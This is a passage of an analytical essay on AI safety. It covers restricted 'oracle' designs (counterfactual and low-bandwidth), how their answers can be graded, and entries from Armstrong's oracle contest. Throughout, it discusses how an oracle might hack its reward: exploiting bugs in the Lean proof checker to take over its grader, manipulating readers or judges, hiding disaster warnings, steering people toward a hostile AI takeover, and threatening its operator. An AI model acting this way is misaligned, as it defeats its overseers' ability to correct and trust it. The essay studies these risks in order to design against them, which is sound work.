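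Under the slightly different rule in *Contest*, the oracle earns its reward if the judges think A did better than B, by any margin. That can change the oracle's answer. Suppose a long shot has a 10% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing, while a steady project is always worth 5. If rivals are always worth 3, the long shot beats its rival 10% of the time and the steady project always does, so the *Contest* rule favors the steady project. Rewarding the size of the difference favors the long shot, whose expected lead is 7, compared with 2 for the steady project. A foundation that hopes for rare breakthroughs should reward the margin.

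The method is expensive and slow. Half the money goes to a rival project that nobody had any particular reason to prefer, and each answer takes a year to grade. The rival project may do some good, so the second grant may not be entirely wasted.

It is also noisy. Suppose project quality follows a bell curve, luck and errors of judgement vary as much as quality does, and the oracle's pick is one standard deviation better than the average project. The pick would then beat a random rival about 72% of the time. An oracle choosing blindly would win half the time, so a single win is weak evidence that the oracle is any good. A conventional statistical test would need about 30 comparisons to tell the two oracles apart reliably. Running them one after another would take 30 years. Running them side by side would leave 30 answers ungraded at once, which the splitting condition is meant to avoid.

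Comparing the oracle's pick with a rival project doesn't necessarily reduce the noise, either. The comparison cancels out influences that both projects share, such as a generous panel of judges or a good year for the field, but it adds the rival's own luck. Let s² be the variance of the shared influences and v² the variance of each project's own luck. Judging the pick alone gives a variance of s² + v², and judging the difference gives 2v², so the comparison is less noisy only when s² is larger than v². The oracle still has an incentive to pick the best project, since luck that affects all projects alike leaves the best one with the highest expected reward. The noise is a bigger problem for people deciding whether to trust the oracle, or for a weaker system that has to learn from its grades.

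Judges might also favor the project they know the oracle chose. A commenter on *Contest* noted that this knowledge could also influence the people running the work, and that the oracle would consider that influence when choosing. The foundation could avoid some of this by funding both projects on equal terms and telling nobody which one the oracle picked. If people found out, donors and talented staff might favor the oracle's choice, and the question could stop being top answer preserving.

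### Whether yes-or-no answers can still steer events

Computers store every text and program as a string of ones and zeros. An oracle that can only answer yes or no could therefore, in principle, dictate any text or program if its users kept asking whether the next digit was a one. On this view, a short list of answers only slows the oracle down.

The argument assumes that users behave unusually. Unless a very short harmful message exists, they would have to ask a long run of questions, about 3,000 for a page of prose, and act on the assembled text without having graded the parts. Few of those answers could be graded separately, because there is usually no fact about whether the seventeenth digit is right until the whole text exists. The splitting condition rules this out. The oracle would also need a reason to work towards something thousands of answers away, which it lacks if it cares only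 about the current episode. If training accidentally gave it a longer-term goal, though, the argument would regain much of its force.

A single answer can also matter, since one yes could lead an army to cross a border. In the forum discussion *How (and why) would an AI develop a desire to escape*, a contributor argues that a navigation app that can only send someone to one of two McDonald's restaurants has no way to change the world, whereas a system that designs a circuit has a much wider channel. The contributor is right about the width of the channel but too confident that a choice between two restaurants can't have large effects. The number of bits measures how many options the oracle chooses between, not how much depends on the choice.

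There is, however, a limit on how far one choice can shift the odds. Suppose that users would otherwise have picked from the list at random, and would have acted on that pick in the same way. For any event X,

highest P(X | o) ≤ |L| × P(X | random pick)

because the random pick lands on the entry most favorable to X once in |L| times. A yes-or-no oracle can at most double the probability of a disaster, and an oracle with 32 options can multiply it by at most 32. If a random pick carries a one-in-a-million risk, the worst of 32 picks carries a risk of no more than 32 in a million. With a million options the same calculation guarantees nothing, since one entry might make the disaster certain.

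Armstrong reasons similarly in *Contest*, where he imagines asking an oracle which of his friends will surprise him most. Because the list is so short, he says, the oracle has only about three bits of influence over what he comes to mean by "surprise".

Limiting an oracle to a short list is reassuring only to the extent that the options on it are safe. A commenter on *Contest* imagines people asking an oracle to choose between courses of action when a hostile AI is about to emerge. One course would stop the hostile AI. Another would let it take over, and it would then give the oracle the highest possible reward. The oracle would recommend the second course, even though people wrote every option and saw nothing wrong with any of them. If there were only two options, a coin toss would lead to the same disaster half the time.

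## Which answers can be graded later, and which cannot?

Both designs reward an oracle for being right, so the right answer has to be known before the episode ends. For the counterfactual oracle, a machine must determine it without human help. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore limit its users to questions they can specify fully in advance. They point out that the answers people read can only be as good as the machine's grading of the unread ones. A low-bandwidth oracle's users may grade its answers themselves, but they still need a result to judge.

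| What grades the answer | Example | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine, at once | A formal proof | Works, and nobody has to lose an answer | Can choose between strategies but can't write the proof |
| Events, fairly soon | A share price or an election | Works, for a world where nobody read the forecast | Works if the answer barely affects the outcome |
| Events, but only if someone acts | Whether a drug works | Works if people run the trial even when the answer is hidden | Works if people try whatever it names |
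| Nothing, or nothing in time | An explanation, a moral question, effects in a century | Doesn't work | Works only with a person's opinion as the grade |

### Proofs and programs

A formal proof comes closest to perfect ground truth. Mathematicians can write one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so a persuasive style makes no difference to the result. Human checking is slower and less reliable. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a prize offered in 1908 for proving it attracted 621 wrong proofs in its first year. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles needed another year to repair it.

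In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of agents running one of its Claude models wrote the 13-million-line proof in 11 days, using 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean accepted the proof on its three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents later reproduced the result in 28.7 hours. No researcher directed them, but they started with 47 proved lemmas from the earlier work, and an automatic grader checked their submissions.

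So automatic grading works even for answers that are too long for anyone to read. But the agents ran commands, tested drafts and divided the work through a shared database. An oracle that gives one answer per episode would have to do all this inside its sealed computer, or prove the theorem one small piece at a time.

Instant grading removes the counterfactual oracle's main drawbacks. Operators can have the proof checker Lean grade every proof and then close the episode before anyone reads the answer, so the oracle has nothing to gain from influencing its readers. Operators also don't have to erase any answers to grade them. And because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether anyone reads it, the answer doesn't describe a hypothetical world where nobody does.

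The low-bandwidth oracle gains much less. The Fermat proof averages about 440 lines per intermediate theorem, and nobody could list the possible proofs in advance for the oracle to choose from. The oracle could pick which of several strategies to try next. It could also label a conjecture true or false, but its users couldn't grade that answer until someone proved or disproved the conjecture.

Checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug the security firm found in Lean while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean had two ways of computing a small slice of a text. For a slice at an extremely distant position, one gave an empty text and the other the whole original. These results contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, so the firm could produce a short, nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem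 with check marks beside it.

The bug was outside Lean's core, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. A careful user could have caught the false proof, because Lean can list a proof's assumptions and this one included an extra assumption about the compiler. Still, an oracle rewarded for passing the check has a reason to look for bugs whenever they are easier to find than proofs. The Lean bug also involved a memory-safety flaw, a type that attackers often use to take control of programs. An oracle that took control of its grader could give itself any reward, so operators should treat every submitted proof as possibly hostile code.

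Tests of ordinary software provide weaker ground truth than proofs. A program could pass 1,000 tests by storing the 1,000 expected outputs and still fail on every other input. Users could demand a proof that the program meets its specification, but they would still have to write a specification that captures what they want.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled Anthropic's code and confirmed that it checks. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he says that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new from the proof, because they already trusted the theorem. He expects the same methods to be more useful on current research, where they could expose papers that depend on unproved assumptions. He also still plans to write something Lean can't grade, a guide that helps people explore the modern proof.

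### Forecasts that events will settle

Forecasts of prices and elections can be graded against the actual outcome, without relying on anyone's opinion. They can also be very short. A probability in whole percentages has 101 possible values, or about 6.7 bits, so either design can give one.

Developers can also collect grades without hiding any answers, by training a model on questions whose outcomes people already know. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The trading firm described earlier would need about 27 years to collect that many grades if it erased one answer a day.

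For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open, gave the model news headlines from before that date and asked for a probability. The reward was −(p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions. They scored the models on 1,265 later Polymarket questions by average squared error, known as the Brier score. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The calibration error measures the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

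| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, combining seven forecasts per question | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model was significantly more accurate than o1 but significantly less accurate than the market. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. In a simulation with one small bet on each question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39. This suggests the trained model's forecasts contained some information that the market prices lacked.

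The scoring rule was proper, but some of the models still learned to be overconfident. GRPO, a common training method, compares several of the model's answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model gives answers of 90% and 100%. Under squared error the expected penalties are 0.09 and 0.10, so 90% is the better answer. But after the division, the closer answer gets +1 and the other gets −1, however small the difference. The 100% answer is closer nine times in ten, so it averages +0.8.

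With this method, 39.3% of the model's forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share dropped to 7.9%. Anyone building a restricted oracle would need to check that the training method preserves the incentive the reward formula is supposed to create.

#### When the past gives away the answer

A well-known weakness of training and testing on past events is that the outcome can leak to the model. Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a model's original training text may include resolved questions, so the model may be remembering the outcome instead of predicting it. A search tool can also misdate an article and so supply news from after the supposed forecast date.

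Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone collects resolved questions in June, and one of them is whether a minister will resign by December. She has almost certainly resigned, because otherwise the question would probably still be open.

Turtel and colleagues took several precautions against leaks. Every forecast in their test was dated after the last training question had resolved. They kept only test questions originally due to close by the time they built the collection, and they used another model to flag headlines that revealed too much. They also showed the model each training question only once, because on a second pass it would have learned the outcomes. A more capable oracle might find leaks that its developers had missed, and its test scores would then exaggerate how well it predicts the future.

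Asking about events that haven't happened yet prevents this, but the developer must again wait for grades. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,047 new questions a day, stores a model's forecasts and uses the outcomes to train the model once they are known. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also delays the reward until the event resolves, and it limits the model to information available when it made the forecast. At *FutureWorld*'s rate, a developer who erased only 1% of answers would still get about 20 grades a day.

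Developers can grade forecasts of market prices faster, by comparing today's forecast with tomorrow's price. But Xu et al. note that prices reflect herding and traders' mistakes, and an oracle graded on those prices would learn to predict the mistakes too.

#### How well AI forecasts now

ForecastBench, a regularly updated test, contains only questions about future events. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. In its first published results, experts clearly beat the best language model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a post from July 2026, reports that several systems have caught up. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

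The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer AI systems. Early rankings can also mislead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that four DeepMind models led the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three had fallen behind by April as more questions resolved. At that time, the best AI's Brier score on questions from prediction markets was 0.059, worse than the superforecasters' 0.039. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on those questions too.

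A separate contest with more recent human forecasts gave similar results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 lead is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

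AI systems can therefore match top human forecasters on ordinary questions that events will settle. Alexander (2026) observes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Restricted oracles could provide much of the value of such a team. However, a sealed oracle couldn't search the web for news as Cassi's system does, so its operators would have to supply the news, as Turtel and colleagues did.

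Oracles are less useful where a market already publishes a price. ForecastBench gives forecasters that price along with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the prices they were given. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none beat the prices, including the superforecasters. Oracles would probably be more useful for questions with no market, such as whether a particular supplier will deliver on time.

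### When someone has to act first

Some outcomes occur only if people make them occur. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a counterfactual oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer well only if people test the treatment during an erasure, when nobody has seen the answer.

This can be affordable. Suppose a company asks about 100 drugs, each answer has an independent 1% chance of being erased, and a trial costs $10 million. Testing every drug would cost $1 billion. With the oracle, the company would run one blind trial on average, costing $10 million, and could use the answers it read to choose its other trials. Patients in the blind trial would need the usual protections, since the hidden answer might have been a warning.

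The requirement is prohibitive for larger decisions. A government that wanted to know what would happen if it left a currency union would have to accept a small chance of leaving at random, without seeing the forecast.

Waiting until people act for their own reasons doesn't solve the problem, because those reasons may be connected to the outcome. Alexander's example is a forecast of how the US economy will do if the Democrats win an election. Voters may elect them because the economy is already bad, and it may then stay bad whoever governs. An oracle graded only after Democratic victories would learn to predict how the economy does when Democrats win, rather than the effect of electing them.

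Choosing the action at random would break the connection. The oracle could give two forecasts, one for acting and one for not acting, and during an erasure a coin toss would decide which to do. Writing a for the action the coin selects, the reward is

R = I_E × S(F_a, o_a)

The oracle can't predict the coin, so it does best by making both forecasts honestly. The difference between them is then its estimate of the action's effect.

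The low-bandwidth oracle avoids some of this difficulty if its answer is the name of the drug to try, because its users can test that drug and reward the oracle if it works. Asking for a probability for every drug and testing only the promising ones is riskier. If the oracle is scored by squared error, an untested drug would score 0, which is the best possible score. The oracle could then guarantee a perfect result by giving every drug a probability too low to prompt a trial.

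Alexander reports that AI models also did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them, about a year before his November 2026 article. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to measure the problem. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with an economy. This gives them plenty of ground truth, but it is uncertain how far skill at predicting the game carries over to real decisions.

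### Answers that come too late

Several explanations for a bank's failure may fit the facts, and no later event will show which is right. Later events also won't settle whether a country should give up some economic growth to save a species. The effects of a policy over a century will eventually be visible, but to grade a prediction of them, a counterfactual oracle's operators would have to keep an erased answer hidden and the grading machine running for 100 years.

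Users can sometimes ask a related question that can be graded sooner, such as what the sea level will be in five years instead of a hundred. The oracle then has an incentive to predict the five-year level accurately, but users have to judge for themselves what it implies about the level in a hundred years.

Disasters create a special problem even when they are close. An oracle can't earn reward for foreseeing an event that would destroy its grading system. Suppose users ask for the probability of such a disaster this year. Its true probability is d, and the oracle answers p. If the grader survives, the oracle earns 1 − p², because the disaster didn't happen. If the grader is gone, the oracle earns nothing. Its expected reward, given that its answer is up for grading, is

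(1 − d) × (1 − p²)

which is highest at p = 0, whatever d is. The oracle does best by answering that there is no danger at all.

The same bias affects questions that don't mention the disaster. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a war that would destroy the grader and reduce next year's harvest from 100 to 20. The expected harvest is 92, but the oracle would forecast 100, because it earns reward only if there is no war. Changing the scoring rule can't fix this, since no reward arrives after the disaster. Users could put the grader somewhere safer, or ask about early signs of a disaster that would appear while the grader still works, such as whether engineers will find new cracks in a dam next month.

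### Questions people could have answered themselves

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) includes oracles among the most promising medium-term proposals it surveys. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also proposed limiting oracles to "safe questions", which a human could answer without help. An oracle limited in this way saves people time but tells them nothing they couldn't have worked out themselves.

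Many questions are either safe in this sense or easy to grade, but not both. Asking for a summary of a long court case is safe because a lawyer could write one, but no automatic system can reliably judge how good the summary is. A forecast of next month's copper price can be graded perfectly once the price is known, but asking for it is not safe because no person could have worked out the price in advance. Adding up a company's accounts is both safe and easy to grade.

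Yampolskiy's limit protects users by restricting the oracle to subjects humans can understand, but it doesn't change the oracle's incentives. Grading its answers later gives the oracle a reason to be accurate about things its users don't understand.

Safe questions can still be valuable when people would take a long time to answer them. Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem was arguably such a question, since mathematicians were already working on it and expected to take years. Buzzard had £1 million over five years for a project that promised to formalize only part of the proof. But a safe question can have an answer that nobody could check by reading. Mathematicians had to rely on Lean to check the 13 million lines, even though they understood the theorem and its original proof.

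### Letting a person give the grade

A person could grade answers that neither a machine nor later events can. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a system designed around this idea. The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn 0. The reward is therefore fixed before the operator can affect anything outside, so the system gains nothing from what happens there.

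This permits much more than either restricted design. The operator can hold a conversation, ask for a research plan or request an argument about ethics, and nobody has to wait for an outcome. Cohen and colleagues say the operator is there to extend the range of tasks, not as a safety measure.

However, the reward depends on what the operator believes. If the operator asks for a bridge design, the system earns the most reward for the design that most convinces the operator before the door opens. Correctness helps only as far as the operator can recognize it. That may be good enough for safe questions, because the operator could have produced the answer and knows what to look for. But the operator is a much poorer judge of answers to questions beyond human ability, which are often the reason for consulting an oracle.

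Cohen and colleagues suggest using later episodes to train the judges. Once a convincing answer has turned out to be wrong, a team could ask for the best argument against the next proposal before deciding whether to accept it. They consider such deception a fault that people can fix by trial and error, because the system has no goals outside the room. That is reasonable for a program that crashes the next day, but less reassuring for a bridge that collapses after ten years, since people may build many more like it before they discover the mistake. They also acknowledge that the system might threaten the operator to get a higher reward, but doubt that the threat would be credible, because the operator could refuse to do anything for the system after leaving.

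A counterfactual oracle can't use this kind of grading without giving up its main protection. A low-bandwidth oracle can use it more safely, because the judges in the research-funding example assess what the chosen project achieved, not anything the oracle wrote. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that users needn't state their standard, because a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what they will approve of.

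That ability also lets the oracle choose projects because they will look good to the judges. Suppose 32 projects vary in true quality, and the judges' ratings contain errors that vary by the same amount and are independent of quality. The best of the 32 would typically be about 2.1 standard deviations above average in quality. An oracle that could predict the ratings perfectly would pick the project the judges will rate highest, and its true quality would typically be only about 1.5 standard deviations above average. The judges would think the project twice as far above average as it really was, but the foundation would still get about 70% of the possible improvement over a random choice.

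A system that writes its own answers could do more damage than one that picks from a human-written list, because it could make a bad answer look better than anything on the list. Wei Dai's condition would prevent this by requiring that the correct label be produced without any influence from the oracle's answer, but the oracle would then be predicting what people would write.

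## Can better questions recover the lost usefulness?

The best entries for the counterfactual design in Armstrong's contest roughly asked the oracle to predict what people would write, which may sound like a poor use of a powerful oracle. Entrants had until the end of August 2019 to suggest questions that were both safe and useful. *Contest* offered $350 for the best question to ask a counterfactual oracle, $350 for the best one to ask a low-bandwidth oracle, and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work.

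After seeing some of the entries, Armstrong added a rule that entrants had to say how long the episode would last and how the operators would work out the reward by the end of it. Entrants also had to justify using several oracles on the same problem. The reward requirement was a problem for entries such as "What is good?" because, as a commenter pointed out, nobody could grade the answer without already having a definition of good.

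Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Wei Dai won the counterfactual prize and shared the low-bandwidth prize with the commenter William_S. Five people split the remaining $300, with half going to the commenter cousin_it for finding a flaw in the counterfactual design.

### Predicting work that people would have done

One of Dai's entries asks a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts that will appear on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, over some future period. After an erasure, the operators wait for the period to end, and a machine-learning model then measures how closely the oracle's posts resemble those that got the most votes. Without an erasure, researchers can read the predicted posts immediately, months before they would have written them. Dai also proposed doing the same for any newspaper, journal or website,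 which could give warning of disasters or help users make money.

Armstrong noticed that the best counterfactual entries all used the oracle to tell people what they would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. This makes it possible to grade questions that otherwise have no ground truth. For example, no later event will show whether an essay on coffee's importance to the economy is good, but once an expert has written such an essay, a machine can compare the oracle's version with it. In the reward formula, F is then the expert's essay instead of a share price.

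The expert writes the essay only after an erasure. Suppose a report takes a team a year and costs $200,000. With an erasure rate of 1%, the expected cost of the human work is $2,000 per question, and 99 times out of 100 the users get their report without waiting a year.

However, the oracle's report will be only about as good as the team's. If the oracle could produce a better argument than any the team would find, including it would lower the reward, because the team's report wouldn't contain it. Users can raise this limit by choosing better people or giving them more time. They can also ask for the best of many pieces of work, as in Dai's entry. If the quality of 200 posts follows a bell curve, the best is typically about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. But people have to be willing to do the work whenever an erasure requires it, so users can't ask for what a thousand scientists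 would discover in a century.

Speed could make up for some of this. Suppose an oracle perfectly predicts what a group of researchers would write over the next three months. They spend a week absorbing the prediction, then ask about the three months after that. Without erasures, they would get through 13 years of work in a year. With an erasure rate of 1%, they would occasionally have to do the three months of work themselves, so the average round would take 1.12 weeks and they would get through about 11.6 years of work.

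Real predictions would contain errors, and later predictions would build on those errors. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of AI research by having models generate papers day by day and adding each one to the literature available for later papers. The generated papers were less diverse than real papers from the same period. They also became less novel over the year, largely because they resembled earlier generated papers. If researchers read mostly predictions of their own work, that work might also become less diverse and less novel.

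### Grading a text by what it resembles

Another experiment by Ajith and colleagues resembles Dai's entry. They gave models the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that a future paper would draw on most, and asked for the new paper's title and abstract. A language model scored each answer's similarity to the real title and abstract from 1 to 10. A paraphrase of the real abstract scored 10, and one of the earlier papers, chosen at random, scored 4.31 on average.

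The best system tested, a GPT-5 agent that could search the older literature, averaged 5.86. It sometimes scored much higher. A paper from September 2025 described a direction in a language model's internal activity that marks questions the model can't answer. Using the paper's key references and a search of earlier literature, the agent proposed nearly the same idea and scored 9. The test is easier than Dai's question because the references reveal a lot about the paper. Newer models did no better. Given only the references, GPT-5.2 averaged 5.60 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.04, compared with 5.64 for GPT-5.

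A similarity score can also reward vagueness. Suppose researchers are equally likely to write either of two posts. Predicting one of them scores 1 if it is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.6. A vague post that partly matches both scores 0.7 either way, so the oracle would write the vague one.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, found signs of this problem. They asked models for five research ideas on each of 52 machine-learning topics, at 12 different dates, and had another model judge whether papers from the following months matched them. When the models worked from a short summary of recent research, the small model Qwen2.5-7B had at least one match 94.9% of the time, compared with 75.6% for GPT-4.1. Qwen2.5's ideas were also broader, though Li and colleagues couldn't tell how much of its lead this explained.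 The scores of a system they trained for the task varied substantially depending on which model judged it. Dai worried that an oracle might write text that exploits flaws in the similarity model used to judge it, and suggested falling back on a simpler measure if that model wasn't secure.

A proper scoring rule would remove the reward for vagueness. The oracle could state how likely each possible next word is instead of writing a post, and its score would be the logarithm of the probability it gave to the real post. The operators could then use those probabilities to draw a post at random. The result would be specific and something researchers might really have written, but it might not be one of the more likely or better possibilities.

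### Messages, forecasts and committees

Cousin_it's entry lets users decide later what the answer should be about. They promise that in a week they will write the message they would most like to have received today, and they ask the oracle to predict it. The message might give the location of a disaster or the result of an experiment.

However, the oracle can reliably include only what it can foresee. If the users would have sent themselves the winning lottery numbers, an oracle scored on similarity does best by making some up, because a message with numbers is more similar to the real one than a message without them. Readers would have trouble telling its forecasts from its guesses.

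In another version, the oracle also chooses when the message arrives. A team starting a risky research program could ask for an alert at the moment it will later wish it had stopped. If the oracle chooses time t and the team would have chosen t*, the reward is −(t* − t)². After an erasure, no alert arrives, and the team names t* at the end of the episode. The delay lets the team keep what it learned before the alert, but the scheme works only if the team can still recognize the danger by the end.

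Forecasting questions are much easier to grade. One entrant suggested asking for a probability on every Metaculus question due to resolve by a certain date, and rewarding the oracle with the points those forecasts would have earned. Ordinary AI systems now forecast such questions well. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August a bot was leading the site's summer cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places. Since good forecasts are already available, a counterfactual oracle would mainly add protection against manipulation.

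A question can still miss what the asker wants to know. An entrant who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled a question about whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. Most forecasters thought lasting peace unlikely and gave a low probability. The countries signed, and the treaty broke down two days later. An oracle that foresaw this would have given a high probability and earned full marks, but its answer would have been little use to someone who wanted to know whether there would be peace.

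Dai's most ambitious entry has the oracle predict what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and a machine then carries out that recommendation. The committee meets only after an erasure. It can recommend asking the oracle another question, so it could ask what each of 20 possible actions would lead to before choosing one.

This would recover much of the speed that oracles lose to agents. A system that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day. An erasure rate of 1% would interrupt the committee 864 times a day, but at the 0.001% that Christiano suggested for human checks, the committee would meet only about once a day. However, nobody would read the answer before the machine acted on it, so the system would be an agent with no person in a position to stop a mistake.

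Grading also becomes riskier. To check a prediction of what an action would lead to, the operators have to take that action after an erasure. If each of 20 candidate actions has a separate 1% chance of erasure, the operators have about an 18% chance of having to take at least one without seeing the oracle's prediction. The committee would need to leave out any action too dangerous to take that way.

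### Telling people where to look

Several of the low-bandwidth entries use the oracle to direct people's attention. Dai's bug finder names a place in a program and a type of bug. Experts look there and reward the oracle according to how serious the bug is. For a program with a million lines and eight types of bug, the answer carries about 23 bits.

Finding bugs suits the design well because experts can check one location much faster than they can search the whole program. Naming a bug also doesn't create it, so there is little risk of a self-confirming answer. But the oracle gains nothing by pointing to a bug that the experts wouldn't recognize. Dai also notes that people could use the answers to attack software as well as repair it.

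The crime-prediction entry that won Dai a share of the prize works in a similar way. The oracle outputs the coordinates of a place and where to look there, such as the basement or a computer's browser history. If the police find enough evidence, they search the suspect more thoroughly, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious the crime turns out to be. Dai says this could be used to run a "minimally intrusive police state".

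The reward doesn't guarantee minimally intrusive searches, because the oracle loses nothing when the police search innocent people. Suppose the police have a 1% chance of finding a crime worth 1,000 points at one address and a 90% chance of finding a crime worth 10 points at another. The expected rewards are 10 and 9, so the oracle sends them to the first address, where they have a 99% chance of finding nothing. The list of places to search is also very long. If the Earth is divided into 10-meter squares, with eight places to look in each, specifying one place takes about 45 bits.

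A related entry uses a counterfactual oracle to predict crimes, but this oracle also misses attacks that would destroy the grader. Dai realized that it might still give some warning if such an attack could fail. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an attack, and an attack would succeed 90% of the time. The grader survives in 55% of cases, including the 5% in which an attack fails, so the oracle would put the chance of an attack at 5/55, or about 9%. Users could treat this as a warning, as long as they remembered that the real danger was much greater.

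William_S's winning entry starts with a plan for building safe AI and a list of possible problems with it. The oracle picks one problem for a team to investigate. The team also investigates a problem chosen at random, then judges which investigation was more useful, much as in the research-funding example. Finding a fatal flaw in the plan early could save years of work.

But the oracle can choose only from worries that someone has already listed. An entrant with a similar proposal admitted that it might also favor problems that produce impressive discussion over ones that produce real insight. A later proposal would let the oracle highlight up to three paragraphs from a huge collection of existing papers, so that nobody would need to think of the problem in advance. There are about 10²⁰ ways to choose three paragraphs from ten million, so the choice could convey about 67 bits of information.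 Although people wrote every paragraph, nobody could check what all the combinations might suggest to a reader.

Another entrant wanted to keep people from knowing which option the oracle preferred. The oracle would rank a million experiments, and a program would choose three at random for people to carry out. The program would reveal the oracle's top ten, and whether the oracle had ordered the three correctly, only after experts had ranked the results. But the top ten isn't a low-bandwidth answer, because a choice of ten experiments from a million carries about 178 bits.

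Ordinary training can already teach models to make some choices of this kind. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained to compare research ideas did at least as well as frontier models, with benchmark results as the ground truth. Each comparison needs only a one-bit answer, and finding the best of 32 ideas would take 31 comparisons. The work covers only language-processing research and leaves open how much such a model would help someone choose what to work on.

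The most general low-bandwidth entry, also from Dai, asks which course of action on a human-written list will have the best consequences. People follow the recommendation and judge the results after a set time. This could be very useful for important decisions, but those are also the decisions where judging too early does the most harm. If the judges meet after a year, the oracle will recommend a policy that brings a boom followed by a crisis in the fifth year over one that brings slower, lasting growth.

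### Giving the person some help

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, tried to raise the limit on quality by letting the person who provides the ground truth consult the oracle. After an erasure, this person can ask the oracle smaller questions before answering the original one. An automatic system then compares the person's answer with the hidden one. Each smaller question has its own chance of an erasure, which the operators handle in the same way.

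The proposal adapts iterated distillation and amplification, a method in which developers repeatedly train a system to imitate a person who has the current version of the system to help. For a question Q and an oracle M, the penalty is

L = d(H(Q|M), M(Q))

where H(Q|M) is the person's answer with the oracle's help, M(Q) is the oracle's own answer, and d measures how different they are. The person might split a hard question into five easier ones, and the person answering each of those could split it again. The oracle would then be predicting the work of a large, well-organized team instead of one person.

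It would also be cheap. Suppose each erasure requires an hour of human work and leads to five smaller questions, and the erasure rate is 1%. The expected human time per question, C, is then

C = 0.01 × (1 + 5C)

which comes to about 38 seconds.

People read the answers to the smaller questions, and what they read affects the ground truth for the main one. Dai asked whether the oracle might shape those answers to make the main answer easier to predict. Christiano replied that an oracle that optimizes only for the current question would have no incentive to do so. Another commenter described how badly things could go if the oracle optimized across questions. It could answer every question with an argument that persuades the reader to give that same argument as their own answer, which would make the oracle's prediction one level up perfect.

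Hubinger suggested rewarding the oracle only when all the smaller answers stay hidden as well. Nobody would then read anything the oracle wrote, so it couldn't manipulate the result. But Dai pointed out that people would have to answer every question themselves. With five subquestions at each of four levels, that makes

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 questions

Answering all 781 questions would take one person about 20 working weeks at an hour each. Six levels would mean 19,531 questions and about ten years of work. For a very hard problem, people would run out of time and money before they finished, so there would be no human answer for the oracle to predict. If each question has a separate 1% chance of erasure, the chance that all 781 are erased is also almost zero. A single draw shared by all the questions would fix that, but it wouldn't reduce the work.

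The proposal takes few resources when people can read the oracle's help, but protecting it against manipulation means withholding that help. Dai thought it made more sense for people to think for a while in the ordinary way and write down their conclusions, as in his own forum entry. Hubinger agreed that this was a good objection.

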